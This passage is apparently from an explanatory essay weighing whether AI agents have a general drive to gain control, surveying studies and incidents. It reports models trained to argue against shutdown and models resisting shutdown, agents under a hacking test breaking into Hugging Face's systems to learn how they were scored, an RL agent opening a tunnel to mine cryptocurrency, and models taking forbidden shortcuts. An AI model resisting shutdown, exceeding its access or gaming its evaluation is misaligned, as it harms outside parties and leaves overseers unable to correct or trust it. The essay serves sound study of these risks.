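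In another experiment, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from the north. All the GPT-4o agents obeyed when the way was safe, but only a third did when they had to cross poison. A survival instinct could have overridden the task, but an agent that cared only about the treasure might also have hesitated, because the prompt warned that stepping on the poison would soon kill it, and it might die before reaching the treasure.

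Training can make a model argue for its own survival. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models on replies that objected to shutdown because it would waste unfinished work and what the system had learned about its users. The trained models then made similar arguments in new conversations about shutdown and replacement. In one conversation that the researchers highlight, an AI judge gave the model 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, but the model only argued for its survival and did not refuse to shut down or deceive anyone.

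### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation was scored.

This fits the explanation that agents seek access because it helps them with the task. An agent that knows how its work will be marked has a better chance of a high mark. If the agents had a general drive to keep options open, we would expect them to collect access unrelated to the test and to try to keep it afterwards.

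The other explanations may have played a part. A hacking test encourages a model to behave like a hacker, and it can make it less clear which targets are permitted. METR also had to infer the agents' motives from what they did and wrote. Still, the incident shows that a system can do real damage to people outside a test without a general drive to keep its options open, apparently just by trying too hard to do well.

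In another incident, a language-model agent opened a network tunnel and mined cryptocurrency during reinforcement learning, according to its developers, although no prompt had asked for either. They described this as an instrumental side effect of training an agent to use tools. But cryptocurrency seems unlikely to help with an ordinary task. If it didn't help, this case fits a general drive for resources better than the Hugging Face break-in does. The behavior could also have been a stray result of the trial and error in reinforcement learning, and one incident isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

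### Does the behaviour grow with capability?

If intelligence is a drive to keep options open, more intelligent models should show more of that drive. If keeping options open is only a means to other goals, the prediction is less definite, because a more capable model is better at noticing useful shortcuts but may also be better at understanding that it shouldn't take them.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured something close to what the identity claim predicts. They estimated how much an agent's actions affect what happens later:

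$$\mathcal{E}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s_t}\big[I(a_t;\,s_*\,|\,s_t)\big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the present situation, $a_t$ is the agent's action, and $s_*$ is a randomly chosen future situation, with nearer ones more likely. As before, $I$ is the mutual information. This measure depends on what the agent actually does under its policy $\pi$, while Klyubin and colleagues' measure does not.

An agent's logs can describe the same situation in different words, so the researchers trained a neural network to recognise descriptions that mean the same thing. In simple puzzles where they could also calculate the answer directly, their estimates were close to it.

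Agents with more empowerment usually did better at their tasks. When the researchers stopped an agent from reasoning in writing before it moved around a small grid, its empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01, and its performance fell too. On three of four kinds of website, the models with the most empowerment were generally the most successful. In airline customer-service tasks, empowerment was 0.59 for a small Qwen model and 0.74 for a much larger one.

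This is what we would expect if control is useful whatever the agent wants. All the agents had tasks to do, and an agent that can't affect anything can't complete a task. The exceptions are a problem for the identity claim. One Qwen model often left the test website for the real internet, where it had high empowerment because it could go to many places, but performed poorly because it couldn't finish its task there. In retail customer service, where all the models did badly, the smaller ones had more empowerment because their invalid commands produced a wide variety of error messages.

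Song and colleagues also hid a username and password on a website and gave an agent tasks that required it to log in. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts, and its estimated empowerment jumped when it entered the correct username and password. A monitor could use such jumps to spot an agent gaining more access than it should. But the jump shows only that the password gave the agent more control. Because the tasks required logging in, we can't tell whether the agent would have looked for the password otherwise.

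Studies of motive give more mixed results. Two findings fit the identity claim. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports that Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals. In Palisade's maths test, the models that resisted most were also the most capable of the thirteen.

Later tests mostly don't show this behaviour increasing with capability. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 almost always complied with verified requests, while Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small model, resisted most of them. In *Instrumental Choices*, Gemini 3.1 Pro took shortcuts in 17 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, although both were leading models. In the treasure experiment, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the poison every time, while several smaller models usually turned back.

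Comparisons like these mix capability with everything else that differs between companies, including how hard each one has trained its models to comply. Following a single model through its training is one way to avoid this. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) does so with OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers released copies from many stages of training. It uses InstrumentalEval (He et al., 2025), a benchmark of 76 tasks on topics such as avoiding shutdown, copying oneself and hiding unwanted behaviour. An AI judge decides whether each answer shows this kind of reasoning.

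| Stage of training | Answers with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25% |
| After training on preferred answers | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22% |
| Final model | 12% |

The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems. The rate fell to less than half its starting level, but it should have kept rising if learning to solve such problems steadily strengthened a drive for options. In a larger model from the same family, the rate also fell, from 36 to 22 per cent.

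The early rise is less certain than the later fall. At step 200, a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of the answers, compared with 88 per cent for the final model. The benchmark also measures what a model writes about a situation, whereas the Hugging Face agents took actions. A model could learn to write less about avoiding shutdown without becoming less likely to avoid it.

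None of these studies varied capability while holding everything else fixed, and neither *ShutdownMod* nor *Instrumental Choices* included the strongest models available by October 2026. Stronger models may also be better at recognising tests. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that a model had recognised a test in the visible text of only 11 of their 1,680 runs. In one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be facing a simulated attack designed to test it, and took the shortcut anyway. But the researchers couldn't count the cases where a model recognised a test and didn't mention it.
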